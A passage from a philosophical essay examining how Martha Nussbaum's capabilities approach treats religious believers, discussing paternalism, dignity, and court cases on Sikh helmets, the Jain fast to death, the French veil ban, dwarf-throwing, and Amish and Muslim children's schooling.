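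Communitarians value another kind of diversity, the existence of many distinct communities. A society can have one kind without the other, since some communities may last only if most of their members never seriously consider leaving. Nussbaum's argument shows how individuals of different faiths might live under the same principles, but not that their communities will survive. A believer who cares most about his community's survival may find that her respect for pluralism gives him less than he hoped for. Still, she seems right to put individuals first in the case of the village, because the elders are asking for power over what other adults may do. The case of children is harder, as the long dispute over Amish schooling shows, and it is also harder to answer the charge that offering an option already favours some ways of life.

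### What it costs a believer to endorse an option

The third step of the argument assumes that believers can support a capability for everyone without giving up much themselves. This is most plausible when their religion forbids something only to them. A monk's vow of celibacy binds only him, so he need not think that married people are doing wrong. He may be glad to live in a country where others can marry.

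A woman who believes in the seclusion of women is in a different position, because her belief is about how women in general should live. Nussbaum argues that she can endorse a small set of liberties for all women although she will use few of them herself, and that she will feel respected because nobody has told her that only autonomous lives are worthwhile. But this asks her to support arrangements that let her neighbours, and in time her daughters, do what she thinks is wrong. People do manage this kind of restraint. Many who think adultery is a grave wrong, for example, don't want the police to punish it. Yet they give something up when they accept this, and Nussbaum passes over that too quickly.

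Accepting the list asks even more of a believer who thinks that one of its options harms someone else. Nussbaum expects that a Roman Catholic can endorse the list without feeling that it belittles her view of Church authority. But the list includes choice in matters of reproduction. If a state takes this to include abortion, and the Catholic thinks that abortion kills a child, it won't reassure her to hear that she need never have one. The distinction between capability and functioning does not help here, because it answers only those who fear being made to do something, and she objects to the option itself. Abstract wording helps a little, since nations can specify reproductive choice in different ways, but then some citizens on the other side will say that they lack a capability to which the list entitles them.

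Believers also have to help pay for capabilities they choose not to use. Nussbaum insists that to secure a capability, a state must provide material and institutional support, not merely refrain from interfering. An Amish taxpayer therefore helps fund elections in which he thinks no one in his church should take part. This is a smaller imposition than making him vote, and all citizens pay for some things they disapprove of. But it requires more of him than tolerating other people's choices, which is all the argument can seem to require when Nussbaum presents only the choice between using an option and declining it.

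A defender could reply that the third step concerns what reasonable believers can accept, and that those who would deny basic liberties to others are not reasonable. This saves the premise, but makes it true by definition if accepting the list is what makes a believer reasonable. Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, includes "the problem of reasonableness" among the criticisms of political liberalism. Nussbaum can avoid circularity only if she can say what makes a view reasonable without mentioning her list. Respect for other people as equals is a natural candidate. The woman who favours seclusion might pass that test while disliking several items on the list, so Nussbaum would still have to persuade her to accept it.

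The nun who vowed obedience would also be agreeing to something less settled than the 2003 paper suggests. There Nussbaum promises religious citizens that they need only endorse a short list of freedoms for political purposes, not freedom as a general good. In *The Central Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) again connects the preference for capabilities with respect for different religious and secular views, but also writes that "freedom has intrinsic value". If this is a claim about what makes any life good, the nun has the same reason to object as she had in 1997. She could more easily accept it as a purely political claim that the state should treat people's options as important whether or not they use them.

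## Functionings still required of adults, 2000–2011

Nussbaum made capability the political goal for adults, but she allowed exceptions. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she thought that governments could sometimes require functionings of adults as well as of children, who have to go to school. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she accepted only one exception for adults. The number of exceptions matters to religious people because each one allows a government to overrule someone who declines what it offers.

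### Four exceptions become one

Begon's doctoral thesis, *Policy Without Paternalism*, examines the exceptions that Nussbaum made in 2000. Nussbaum wrote that some capabilities are so important that governments may promote the functioning itself, and she named health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason as areas where governments already did this with good reason. She defended health and safety rules on the ground that "health is a human good that has value in itself, independent of choice". She thought a government could act on that value even if doing so bypassed people's choices to some extent. She was also willing to stop people from permanently signing away some capabilities.

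| Area | Position in 2000 | Position in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Governments may promote healthy functioning, partly bypassing choice | People choose how healthily to live; legislatures may still make reasonable safety rules |
| Affiliation | Governments may sometimes promote the functioning | No exception |
| Practical reason | Governments may sometimes promote the functioning | No exception |
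| Dignity | Governments may promote the functioning | Governments must treat everyone with respect and humiliate nobody |
| Giving up a capability for good | Governments may sometimes prevent it | Slavery banned; organ sales, hard drugs and risky sports left to reasonable disagreement |

Traditional believers gain most from the loss of the exception for practical reason. If a government could require adults to reflect critically on how they live, officials might take an interest in a nun who has promised to obey her superior and prefers not to reconsider. Without an exception for affiliation, a hermit can likewise turn away company. A government can still make him pay taxes, because other people are entitled to what the taxes pay for. Begon thinks that reasons of this kind, which don't involve distrust of anyone's judgment, are available for all the policies that Nussbaum defended in 2000.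 (Claassen later classified the exceptions in detail.)

The change is smaller for health and safety. Nussbaum gave up a general reason for overriding people's choices about their health, but she did not rule out every law that overrides them. In 2011 she still finds reasonable safety regulation plausible and leaves most such matters to ordinary legislative politics. But a legislature may not remove an option if doing so would infringe freedom so gravely that people's lives became incompatible with human dignity. She gives boxing without gloves as an example of an option someone might defend on this ground, and she expects few cases to be so serious.

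Much of safety law can be justified without the reason she gave up. Shoppers can't test their food for contaminants and tenants can't inspect the wiring inside their walls, so food standards and building codes mostly give people the safety they would choose if they had the time and knowledge. Seat belt and crash helmet laws are different, because people know whether they are wearing a belt or a helmet.

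### Arneson on healthy living

The American philosopher Richard Arneson wants governments to promote health itself. As Nussbaum describes his position, they should use their power to make people live healthily. Begon lists him among several critics who thought that Nussbaum should accept the paternalism implicit in her theory and aim openly at functionings.

Claims that many people accept support his conclusion. Health is good for a person whether or not she chose it, and someone who never takes the opportunity to be healthy gains nothing from it. Nussbaum herself grants that capabilities would be pointless if nobody used them. Unhealthy choices also often reduce a person's later options. If a government gets a smoker to stop at thirty, he will probably be able to do more at sixty, so even someone who cares only about capabilities has some reason to approve.

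Begon discusses a related argument by the philosopher David Archard, who suspects that some gains in health could make up for losing the choice of one's own health care. Her answer depends on why a person makes a choice that is bad for their health. Someone who trusts homeopathy may want to be healthy but be misinformed, in which case other people can correct his information and leave the decision to him. A Jehovah's Witness may also want to be healthy, but refuse a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. Someone else may have decided, after long thought, that he no longer wants to live. Neither of the last two is mistaken about health. If a doctor overrode their decisions, better health would not compensate them, because they wanted something else more.

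In a brief reply to Arneson in 2011, Nussbaum says that she and Sen disagree with him because they value choice highly, and that there is a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities. This won't satisfy a believer who values obedience more than choice. She gave a better answer in *Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities* (2000), her response to Arneson and three other critics. In a passage that Begon quotes, she considers it inappropriate for politics to endorse any particular comprehensive account of ethical value. To promote healthy living, a government would have to decide how much health matters compared with prayer, work and pleasure, and religions disagree about that.

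She published this answer in the same year as the book in which she let governments treat health as good whether or not people choose it. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and she was right to keep the one that respects disagreement. The argument about the smoker's later options still has some force, but it supports warnings and help with quitting more clearly than it supports compulsion, and it doesn't apply to a short religious fast that does no lasting harm.

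### Paying a penny for respect

Nussbaum kept one exception, for respectful treatment by the government. She imagines that the United States gives every citizen a penny, then treats citizens respectfully if they pay it back and humiliates them if they keep it. Nussbaum argues that a government must treat everybody respectfully and should not make respect optional.

The scheme is troubling because it seems to satisfy the usual test for a capability. The government gives everyone the penny that respect costs, so a citizen who keeps the penny has chosen to go without respect, just as a man who fasts has chosen to go without food. Even Nussbaum's list of capabilities might seem to permit the scheme, since it includes "being able to be treated as a dignified being", and everyone is able to be treated that way for a penny.

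The scheme is wrong because respect differs from food. A man who declines food goes without it, and nobody does anything to him. If he keeps the penny, officials humiliate him. His choice doesn't change what they are doing or relieve them of responsibility for it.

The offer is also disrespectful to the people who accept it. A meal is just as nourishing if a person was free to refuse it. But if a government treats a woman respectfully only because she has paid, however little, it has told her that she may be humiliated if she doesn't pay. The government therefore can't make respect optional without failing to give it. Nussbaum explains the exception by saying that dignity and respect are central to how she arrived at the whole list.

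The exception applies to officials and leaves believers almost entirely free. A penitent may kneel in the street, wear rags or ask his abbot to rebuke him in front of the other monks. He can't require a clerk at the tax office to insult him, even if he thinks it would be good for his soul. This only slightly restricts what he can get other people to do. The penny example doesn't support a law against humbling oneself, which would apply to the penitent himself and take away a practice that many religions value.

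Begon describes another way a government could fail to respect people while leaving them free. She imagines a government that allows homosexual sex between consenting adults but considers it harmful and wrong, and so insults some of its citizens without interfering with them. Similarly, Muslims could reasonably complain if a health ministry permitted the Ramadan fast but officially classed it as self-harm. Begon thinks Nussbaum's own theory is open to this objection, because it starts from functionings that Nussbaum considers part of a good life and seems to imply that people who decline them live less well. Nussbaum can reply that she ranks capabilities for political purposes and leaves it to citizens to judge whole lives. Her exception for respect gives her another reason to insist on this, because officials who looked down on people for declining a functioning would violate it.

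### The social bases of self-respect

Nussbaum's list includes "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation". Rawls had already included the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes. Nussbaum connects them with rules against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, caste and religion. The list includes these conditions, which governments can create, but not the feeling of self-respect.

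The feeling of self-respect would be a poor guide to injustice. A judge with every advantage may despise himself because he is depressed, while a servant whose employers beat her may be proud of how well she bears it. A government that aimed to make people feel self-respect would see a problem in the judge's case but not in the servant's. It would also have to concern itself with people whose religion teaches them to think little of themselves.

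A monk who has renounced self-regard might own nothing, beg for his food and sincerely call himself the worst of sinners. He would score badly on a test of self-esteem and would welcome the result. But his vote counts as much as anyone else's, the police will investigate if someone assaults him, and hospitals will treat him on the same terms as other patients. He has the social bases of self-respect, so on Nussbaum's view he lacks nothing that the state owes him, and officials have no reason to try to raise his opinion of himself.

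A man of low caste might think as little of himself as the monk does and give similar answers to a questionnaire. But his neighbours keep him away from the village well and officials make him wait outside their offices, so he lacks the social bases of self-respect. As with fasting and starving, the shared condition doesn't distinguish the two men, and an observer has to look at how others treat them.

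The monk's dependence on alms doesn't reduce his dignity either. In her Tanner Lectures, Nussbaum (2003) rejects the contrast she finds in Immanuel Kant between human dignity and our animal nature. She thinks bodily need, including the need for care, is an aspect of dignity. She developed this idea mainly to explain what societies owe to people with mental disabilities, but it also applies to religious poverty.

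Still, Nussbaum holds that each person deserves equal respect "even if people don't always take that view about themselves". The monk probably won't object, since a man who thinks himself the worst of sinners need not want officials to rank citizens by their sins. Someone who believes his birth makes him inferior to people of other castes may well object, but Nussbaum's government will treat him as an equal anyway. It doesn't have to correct his beliefs to justify this, because if officials could humiliate anyone who agreed to it, they would have an incentive to press people to agree, and the least powerful would find it hardest to refuse.

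Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, gives dignity a key role in her conception of justice. But she concedes in *Creating Capabilities* that the notion is vague and that people can apply it capriciously if they use it in isolation. She makes it more definite by linking it to other ideas, especially respect, and by asking how a proposed entitlement relates to entitlements that people already accept. Her warning about capricious use is a good one, because a government can easily claim to protect the dignity of people who don't want its protection.

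### Slavery contracts and vows of obedience

Slavery looks like a second exception. Nussbaum expects virtually everyone who uses the capability approach to agree that slavery should be illegal, even if a majority favours it or the slave has signed a contract. But monks and nuns also promise to obey, often for life, and a ban that covered them would seriously restrict religious freedom.

Begon defines slavery roughly as a work contract that places no limits on what the worker can be told to do and doesn't let him leave. Neither feature is always objectionable. Monks and nuns live by rules that govern almost every moment of the day, and most people accept this. Adults may make decisions they can't reverse, such as being sterilised. According to Begon, slavery is objectionable because the master profits from it and stops the slave from leaving when he wants to and otherwise could. The master's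 profit also makes it likely that the slave never agreed freely. She thinks a government may ban such contracts because it can rarely be confident that they are voluntary.

Begon adopts the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that a court may refuse to enforce an exploitative contract because the community has no duty to assist in exploitation. The court then doesn't have to claim to know the worker's interests better than he does. On this reasoning, a nun loses nothing under a ban on slavery. She can keep her vow for life, and the police won't return her to the convent if she decides to leave.

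Selling a kidney or using heroin may also destroy capabilities, but Nussbaum thinks reasonable people disagree about these cases. She notes that societies usually compromise on them, though not always sensibly, and that in 2011 alcohol remained legal while marijuana was mostly illegal. She is firm only that nobody may destroy children's capabilities.

### Turbans and crash helmets

Britain made crash helmets compulsory for motorcyclists in 1973. Many Sikh men wear a turban as a religious duty and can't put a helmet over it. One Sikh man who kept riding in his turban was fined twenty times between 1973 and 1976. Parliament exempted turban-wearing Sikhs in 1976, and British law still contains the exemption. The man also complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected his complaint in *X v. United Kingdom* (1978). It considered helmets a necessary safety measure and thought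 that protecting health justified any interference with his religion. In 2019, Germany's Federal Administrative Court denied an exemption to a Sikh man who could drive a van instead.

In 2003, Nussbaum called the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet "neutral and trivial in itself, probably bad in use", and added that it remains trivial even if riders would pay a great deal for it. This seems right about a man who likes the wind in his hair. But a helmet law makes an observant Sikh choose between riding a motorcycle and following his religion, much as compulsory Saturday work makes observant Jews choose between their job and their religion.

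Nussbaum can accommodate him because, as she told Sen, much depends on how one specifies a freedom. The freedom to ride without a helmet sounds trivial, but if it is described as the freedom to use the roads while observing one's religion, it falls under religious exercise, which is on her list. She would then have to weigh it against safety, which might sometimes matter more, since a man who can drive a van loses less than one whose work requires a motorcycle. But in her 2003 remark she classifies the freedom too quickly, before asking who wants it and why.

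The exemption depends on a rider's religion, so someone who simply prefers to take the risk still has to wear a helmet. Aiming at capabilities was supposed to avoid this problem. A general right to ride bareheaded would treat everyone alike, but Nussbaum would let a legislature refuse it.

The German court also reasoned that helmets protect other people, including rescue workers, who could be traumatised by a rider's serious head injury. In Begon's example, a park ranger who forbids a hiker to take a dangerous route because he is worried about her future widower is acting paternalistically, since her marriage is her own affair. If he forbids it because he does not want to have to rescue her, he is not acting paternalistically, since he is deciding about his own risks. The same is true of a helmet law based on the burden to rescuers. That burden may still be too small to outweigh a religious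 duty, especially when few riders would claim the exemption.

### The Jain fast to death

Some Jains end their lives by a religious fast called *sallekhana* or *santhara*. A person who is usually very old or terminally ill takes a vow, gives up food and eventually water, and dies. Jains distinguish the fast from suicide because they see it as a calm renunciation of the body and its passions rather than an escape from distress. In 2006 Nikhil Soni, a lawyer, asked the Rajasthan High Court to stop the practice. The court ruled in his favour on 10 August 2015, holding that the constitutional right to life includes no right to die and that the fast is not an essential practice of the Jain religion. It told the state to treat those who fast as attempting suicide and those who help them as abetting it. After large protests by Jains, the Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling on 31 August 2015.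 The appeal was still pending ten years later.

Nussbaum's earlier position lets governments stop people from permanently giving up capabilities. Since death removes every capability, this gives a government a strong reason to stop the Jain fast to death. In 2011 Nussbaum no longer gives governments this general reason. She leaves acts that destroy capabilities to public debate, and asks whether removing the option would make someone's life incompatible with human dignity. A devout Jain near death could argue that force-feeding her would do that.

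Her list also supports the Jain. It protects religious observance, and it defines the capability for life as being able to live to the end of a life of normal length, without dying "before one's life is so reduced as to be not worth living". An old, terminally ill woman with access to food and medical care has had that ability. A healthy thirty-year-old who took the same vow would be a much harder case.

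The High Court's reasoning shows a weakness of relying on freedom of religion alone. Because the judges protected only essential practices, they had to decide what Jainism requires, and they disagreed with many Jains. If governments aim at capabilities, they have to find out whether the person chose the fast and can still stop, regardless of whether it is essential to the religion.

That is difficult, and it gives the court's supporters their best argument. Relatives may gain prestige from a holy death, or relief from the work of nursing, and someone weakened by hunger may not be able to change her mind once a crowd has gathered to honour her. Begon's account of slavery suggests that a government could insist that food remain within reach, that nobody hold the person to her vow, and that someone with no stake in the outcome ask her privately whether she wants to go on. These conditions would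 restrict how families and communities conduct the fast but still let her complete it.

### The French ban on full-face veils

A French law of October 2010, in force since April 2011, forbids people to cover their faces in public places. An offender faces a fine of up to €150 or a citizenship course. Forcing another person to cover her face is a separate offence, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €30,000. The applicant in *S.A.S. v. France* was a young French Muslim who wore the full veil some of the time. She said that neither her husband nor anyone else pressured her to wear it, and she was willing to show her face for security checks.

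On 1 July 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by fifteen votes to two, but it rejected several of the French government's arguments. France had argued that the veil offends human dignity. The Court replied that respect for dignity could not justify a general ban. It noted that the veil expresses a cultural identity, and that it had no evidence that the women who wore it meant to show contempt for anyone. It also held that a state cannot invoke equality between the sexes to ban a practice that women themselves defend.

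This fits the distinction between a duty on officials and a ban on humbling oneself. Even someone who thinks the veil degrading has to admit that a woman who chooses it is not humiliating anyone else. The offence of forcing someone to wear it protects women from other people, whereas the general ban restricts the women themselves, including the applicant, whose account of her dignity differed from the government's.

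The Court accepted the ban for another reason, which it called "living together". It reasoned that faces are important in social contact, and that others have a right to live in a place where people can interact openly. This reasoning resembles the exception for affiliation that Nussbaum made in 2000 and later dropped, because the ban requires women to take part in social contact they would rather decline. On her list, affiliation is the ability to engage in social interaction. A passer-by doesn't lose this ability because one woman won't show him her face, any more than he loses it when somebody on a train refuses to talk. So the Court's reason is weak if capabilities are the goal. The two dissenting judges similarly objected that nobody has a right to contact with other people in public if those people don't want it.

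The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, disagreed with the Court in 2018. In two cases brought by women France had fined, it found that the ban violated their freedom of religion and discriminated against them. Its findings don't bind French courts as a domestic judgment does, and France has kept the law.

### Dwarf-throwing

In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), dignity took priority over the performer's choice. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money in nightclubs by letting customers throw him a short distance onto an airbed while he wore protective clothing. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these shows. A lower court annulled the ban, but in 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld it. The court ruled that respect for human dignity is part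 of public order, so a mayor may ban such a show even if the performer consents and is physically safe. Wackenheim complained to the Human Rights Committee that the ban discriminated against him. He said that there was little other work for people like him in France, and that for him dignity meant having a job. The Committee ruled against him in July 2002, and the principle that dignity is part of public order remains French law.

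Wackenheim and the woman in the veil both said that they had chosen freely, but one difference counts against him. Nobody else has to do anything for a woman to wear a veil, whereas Wackenheim's customers handled him as an object for their amusement. His case is closer to the penny example, in which other people also do the humiliating. But private customers threw him, and Nussbaum's exception concerns the government. She does want laws against discrimination by private employers, but those laws protect people who have not agreed to unequal treatment. That leaves open whether the state should also stop private humiliation that an adult accepts. A general rule against it would also cover the abbot who rebukes a penitent at the penitent's request.

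A better argument for the ban concerns other people with dwarfism. If the shows encourage strangers to treat them as objects of fun, the shows weaken the social bases of self-respect for people who never agreed to them. Nobody has to tell Wackenheim that he has misunderstood his own dignity to make this argument, but it needs evidence that the shows have this effect, and the Committee cited none in its short reasoning. Even with such evidence, the government would owe something to Wackenheim, who lost his living for the sake of others. Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis, so a state that closes one of the few jobs open to him has a reason to help him find another.

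## Children in traditional communities, from 1972 to the present

By 2011 Nussbaum had dropped most of the functionings she was once willing to require of adults, but she still required them of children. A government that follows her lets a man fast and his wife stay home on election day, but it sends their daughter to school even if all three object. This matters more to many religious groups than the rules for adults, because a group dies out if its children don't take up its way of life.

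Most capability theorists who have considered the question agree with her. Schweiger and Graf (2015), in *Social Justice for Children*, call their view "in large part a functioning approach". They hold that every child is entitled to reach a minimum level of health, education and other important functionings, and that this entitlement shifts to capabilities as the child matures. They are partly answering the philosopher Colin Macleod's objection that the capability approach presupposes people who can make their own decisions, which young children can't.

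### Immaturity and preparation

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum defends compulsory schooling, compulsory health care and an age of consent for sex that protects children's bodies "whether they like it or not". She gives two reasons for such rules in a passage that Schweiger and Graf quote. The first is the child's "cognitive immaturity", and the second is that people often need to exercise a function in childhood to have the capability as adults.

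Immaturity and preparation usually support the same policy. A six-year-old who refuses to learn to read doesn't understand what she is refusing, and she will need to read when she grows up. But preparation can't explain why children should be happy. Suppose children who did mathematics for ten hours a day became adults just as capable as children who had spent their afternoons playing. Preparation would then give no reason to let them play. It also can't explain why a dying baby should be fed, or why a child who will die at five should have pain relief, company and someone to read to her.

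Immaturity applies to both of these children, because it depends only on what they can't yet do. But it explains only why a child's refusal doesn't settle the matter, not what she should be given or whether her parents or the government should decide. A father who keeps his daughter away from school can appeal to her immaturity as easily as a school inspector can. This reason also weakens as she grows up, while preparation may still apply to a clever fifteen-year-old who understands well what she would miss by leaving school.

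Schweiger and Graf therefore add a separate claim, that children need certain functionings to have a good childhood. In their view, justice concerns both a child's "well-being" now and her "well-becoming", or how her life will go later. They argue that offering a toddler more options does not make her freer, and that having to decide too much may overburden her. They also imagine grown-up children reproaching their parents and the state for letting them leave school at seven or avoid the dentist. That imagined complaint is a useful test of whether a childhood prepared someone for adulthood. A child who dies young can never make that complaint, so the claim about a good childhood has to cover her.

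### When children's own choices begin to count

Ballet, Biggeri and Comim, three economists whom Schweiger and Graf quote, describe growing up as a repeated process. In Sen's notation, a child's capability set *Q*ₙ at time *n* depends on the functionings *b*ₙ she has achieved, her abilities and resources, and the constraints on her. A choice from *Q*ₙ produces new functionings *b*ₙ₊₁, which help to determine the next capability set. A girl who can read at six has more to choose from at ten, and what she chooses at ten affects what she can study at fifteen. If she misses an early step, her later capability sets are smaller. The model does not specify who makes each choice. Parents make nearly all of them for a baby, while an adolescent makes many of her own.

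Schweiger (2021), in *What Kind of Functionings Matter for Global Justice for Children?*, doubts that a single test of maturity can determine when to switch from functionings to capabilities. He borrows the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall's distinction between local and global autonomy. Local autonomy, which children have early, is the ability to make small choices, such as what to wear or which hobby to take up. Global autonomy is the ability to make choices that shape a whole life, such as whom to marry or what work to do. Franklin-Hall thinks adults may sometimes overrule even teenagers who reason as well as adults do, because young people benefit from a protected period in which to gain experience. Schweiger partly agrees, but thinks children should still make many choices, both for practice and because choosing is good for them while they are children.

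He proposes that we consider the child's abilities, what she needs at her stage of development, how severe a bad decision would be, whether she could reverse it, and whether anyone would help her think it through. A few months of school are not enough, and learning to read is worth more at five than at twenty-five or eighty-five. For young children, he would check the functioning itself. For example, a doctor should weigh and measure a child to find out whether she is well nourished, because having the opportunity to be well nourished isn't enough.

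Nussbaum also gives more weight to children's choices as they grow. In a 2012 article on children's rights, Rosalind Dixon and Nussbaum argue that children should have as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. For adolescents, this may include the right to make their own religious choices, which both parents and governments would have to respect.

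### A fasting vow for a three-year-old

On 21 March 2025 a three-year-old girl with a brain tumour died in Indore, in central India, soon after a monk had given her the Jain vow of fasting to death. According to The Independent's *Toddler's death in Indian religious fasting ritual sparks outrage and legal review*, she improved after an operation in January but then became worse. On the day she died, doctors fitted a feeding tube and her parents went to the monk. He told them that she was near death and advised the vow, and the family agreed. Her mother said she wanted her daughter to be happy in her next birth. The girl died forty minutes after the ritual according to the newspaper, but ten minutes after it according to her mother in NDTV's *Terminally Ill 3-Year-Old 'Fasts To Death' In Jain Ritual, Experts Raise Concerns* (2025).

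The case became public in May, after a private record book had certified the girl as the youngest person to take the vow. Pranshu Jain, a 23-year-old activist, then asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to forbid the vow for anyone under eighteen or of unsound mind. On 8 July 2025 the court gave the national and state governments, the National Human Rights Commission and the parents four weeks to reply, according to PTI's *Death of 3-year-old girl due to 'Santhara'* (2025). The press does not appear to have reported a ruling since.

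LiveLaw's *MP High Court Issues Notice On PIL Over Minor's Death* (2025) reports that the petition alleges the family left the girl in a room to starve. This is hard to reconcile with the reported times, because forty minutes is too short for someone to starve to death. She was already very ill, and the vow may have shortened her life only slightly or not at all.

The petition's better argument is that, by the Jains' own rules, only someone who understands the vow and consents to it can take it. The monk's claim that the girl had the religious understanding of a fifty-year-old is not credible. Sen's definition of fasting as a choice leads to the same conclusion. A parent can't make that choice for a child, so despite the certificate, if the girl went without food that evening, she was not fasting.

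The argument from preparation for adulthood doesn't apply here, because she was not going to grow up. Other people owed her comfort. A doctor familiar with the case said that she should have been in hospital receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering. Families and doctors sometimes stop feeding a dying child through a tube because it only prolongs pain, and they can be right to do so. But they have to decide by asking what is best for the child in the time she has left. Her parents seem to have acted out of love, and according to their beliefs the vow did her a great service. But a state whose citizens disagree about rebirth can't count that as a benefit to her.

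Older children are harder cases because they can have their own reasons for following a religious practice. DW's *Police probe parents of teen who died after 68-day fast* (2016) reports that police in Hyderabad opened a culpable homicide case that year after a thirteen-year-old Jain girl died at the end of a religious fast. There is little reason to stop a thirteen-year-old from skipping meals on a holy day. But a fast of 68 days can do severe and permanent harm, so on Schweiger's criteria her parents should have stopped it even if she had begged them not to.

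In September 2026 the Madhya Pradesh High Court ruled on the case of a twenty-year-old woman who wanted to renounce the world and become a Jain nun against her parents' wishes. The Indian Express' *Parents can't obstruct daughter's decision to become Jain Saadhvi* (2026) reports that the judge expressed sympathy for the parents but held that nobody may obstruct an adult's choice. He directed the police to act if anyone tried to coerce her.

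### Amish teenagers and high school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out at fourteen or fifteen, after the eighth grade. Yoder and Miller were Old Order Amish, and Yutzy belonged to a related church. A county court fined each of them five dollars. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is still the leading American decision on religious exemptions from schooling.

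The Amish accepted eight grades of schooling, which were enough for their children to learn to read the Bible, keep accounts and deal with their neighbours. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition and worldly success, and because it took teenagers away from home in the years when they should be learning farm and household work and preparing to join the church. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school might eventually destroy their communities.

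Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, ruled that the law violated the families' right to practise their religion. Wisconsin had argued that children need education to become competent citizens and to support themselves. Burger accepted both aims but thought that one or two more years of school would do little for either, since the Amish trained their teenagers in practical work and had supported themselves for centuries. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but was more worried about the children. He pointed out that many left the Amish as adults and had to make their way in the wider world (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*).

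In *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had considered the interests of the parents and the state but had not asked what the children wanted. He wrote that "the children themselves have constitutionally protectible interests" (quoted in Foster, 2009). Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that she too objected to high school on religious grounds, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. The other two children had not testified, and he wanted a court to hear from them before deciding their parents' cases. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that any of the children disagreed with their parents.

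Immaturity is only a weak reason for Wisconsin to overrule Frieda, who was fifteen and could explain what she believed, and an equally weak reason for a father to overrule a fifteen-year-old who wants to stay at school. Douglas was right about this, and Stewart's reply misses the point, because a record can't show disagreement if nobody has asked. But hearing the children would not have solved everything. A teenager who depends on her parents for her home may not contradict them in front of a judge, and leaving school at fourteen is more like choosing an occupation than a hobby. Someone who accepts Franklin-Hall's argument for a protected period might keep Frieda at school despite her testimony.

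How much the extra years of school prepare a child depends on what the child does later. A girl who spends her life on an Amish farm probably gains more from two years of practical training than from two years of high school. If she leaves at twenty, she may find that most employers want a diploma. Nobody can know at fourteen which life she will lead. Burger answered part of this worry by noting the lack of evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society. But the capabilities on Nussbaum's list go beyond supporting oneself. A man can earn his living as a carpenter and still lack the schooling he would need to do other work he might prefer, or to follow an argument about his rights.

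The ruling is still defensible, mainly because the children missed so little schooling. After eight grades they could read, write and calculate, and those who left the community could return to education as adults, though later and with more difficulty. An exemption starting at age eight would be different, because it would leave children without the abilities they needed to make up the lost schooling.

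### Compulsory swimming lessons in Basel

In *Osmanoğlu and Kocabaş v. Switzerland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the refusal to exempt two young Muslim girls from mixed swimming lessons at primary school in Basel. Their parents agreed that the Koran did not require girls to cover themselves before puberty, but believed that they had to prepare their daughters for the rules that would apply later. The school authorities excused girls from mixed lessons only from puberty, but they would let the daughters wear burkinis, which cover most of the body, and change and shower away from boys. When the parents still refused to send them, the authorities fined the couple 1,400 Swiss francs in total. The Court ruled unanimously that the fines interfered with the parents' freedom of religion but did not violate it.

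The girls were much younger than the Amish teenagers, so their immaturity is a stronger reason for not leaving the matter to them. Learning to swim also prepares a child for later life and may save her from drowning. But the parents said their daughters were having private swimming lessons, which would have served that purpose equally well. The Court answered that the girls were meant to take part in lessons with all the other pupils as well as learn to swim. It gave great weight to the school's role in social integration, especially for children of foreign origin.

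This resembles the argument about "living together" with which the same court upheld the French ban on face veils. It is more convincing about children, because a child who never mixes with other people may not learn how, while an adult who avoids company already knows. But these girls mixed with boys all week at an ordinary school, so one more shared lesson probably made little difference. The best argument for the ruling is that the requirement was only a small burden on the girls. A girl who swims with boys at eight can still cover herself at thirteen, and the school would have excused her by then.

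The parents could reply that modesty is a habit, and that people learn habits before they understand the reasons for them. That is true, and the argument that schooling prepares children for adult life relies on the same fact about reading and arithmetic. The parents were also trying to equip their daughters for adult life, as they understood it. The authorities therefore needed a reason to think that their own form of preparation mattered more. They had one for teaching the girls to swim, but a much weaker one for teaching them in mixed classes.

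### The right to an open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a general principle for such cases in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He observed that adults can violate some of a child's rights before she is able to use them. A baby can't yet walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Feinberg calls these rights "rights-in-trust", because adults must preserve them until the child is old enough to use them. An upbringing that prepares a child for only one way of life can violate them in a similar way. He concluded that education should send children into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible".

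Feinberg's rights-in-trust fit Nussbaum's distinction between internal and outside obstacles. A government can open a polling station on the day a woman turns eighteen, but it can't give her a childhood's worth of schooling that day. Feinberg's conclusion is too strong, however. Every upbringing closes some options, because a child's time is limited. An Amish boy who learns to farm with horses and speaks a German dialect at home can do things that a boy from the suburbs never will, and no school could keep both futures fully open for either of them. Nussbaum requires only that children reach a threshold, and once a child is sure to reach it, parents may favour their own way of life as much as they like.

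Traditionalists object even to this more modest demand, because some ways of life depend on people who never seriously consider living otherwise. If a school teaches children to compare ways of life and choose among them, the parents' own way becomes one option among several, and for many believers that already changes what it is. The American political theorist William Galston, in *Liberal Purposes* (1991), defended a right to live an unexamined life and thought that parents might need protection from sceptical influences to pass such a life on.

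They are probably right that this kind of schooling makes some traditions harder to pass on, though it is difficult to know by how much. The Amish population has grown several times over since 1972, but the exemption was in place throughout, so we can't tell from its growth what two more years of school would have done. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wanted schools to teach all children their basic rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that they would not remain believers out of ignorance. He conceded that this might in practice make children more liberal in their whole outlook, and thought that society might have to accept the result with regret.

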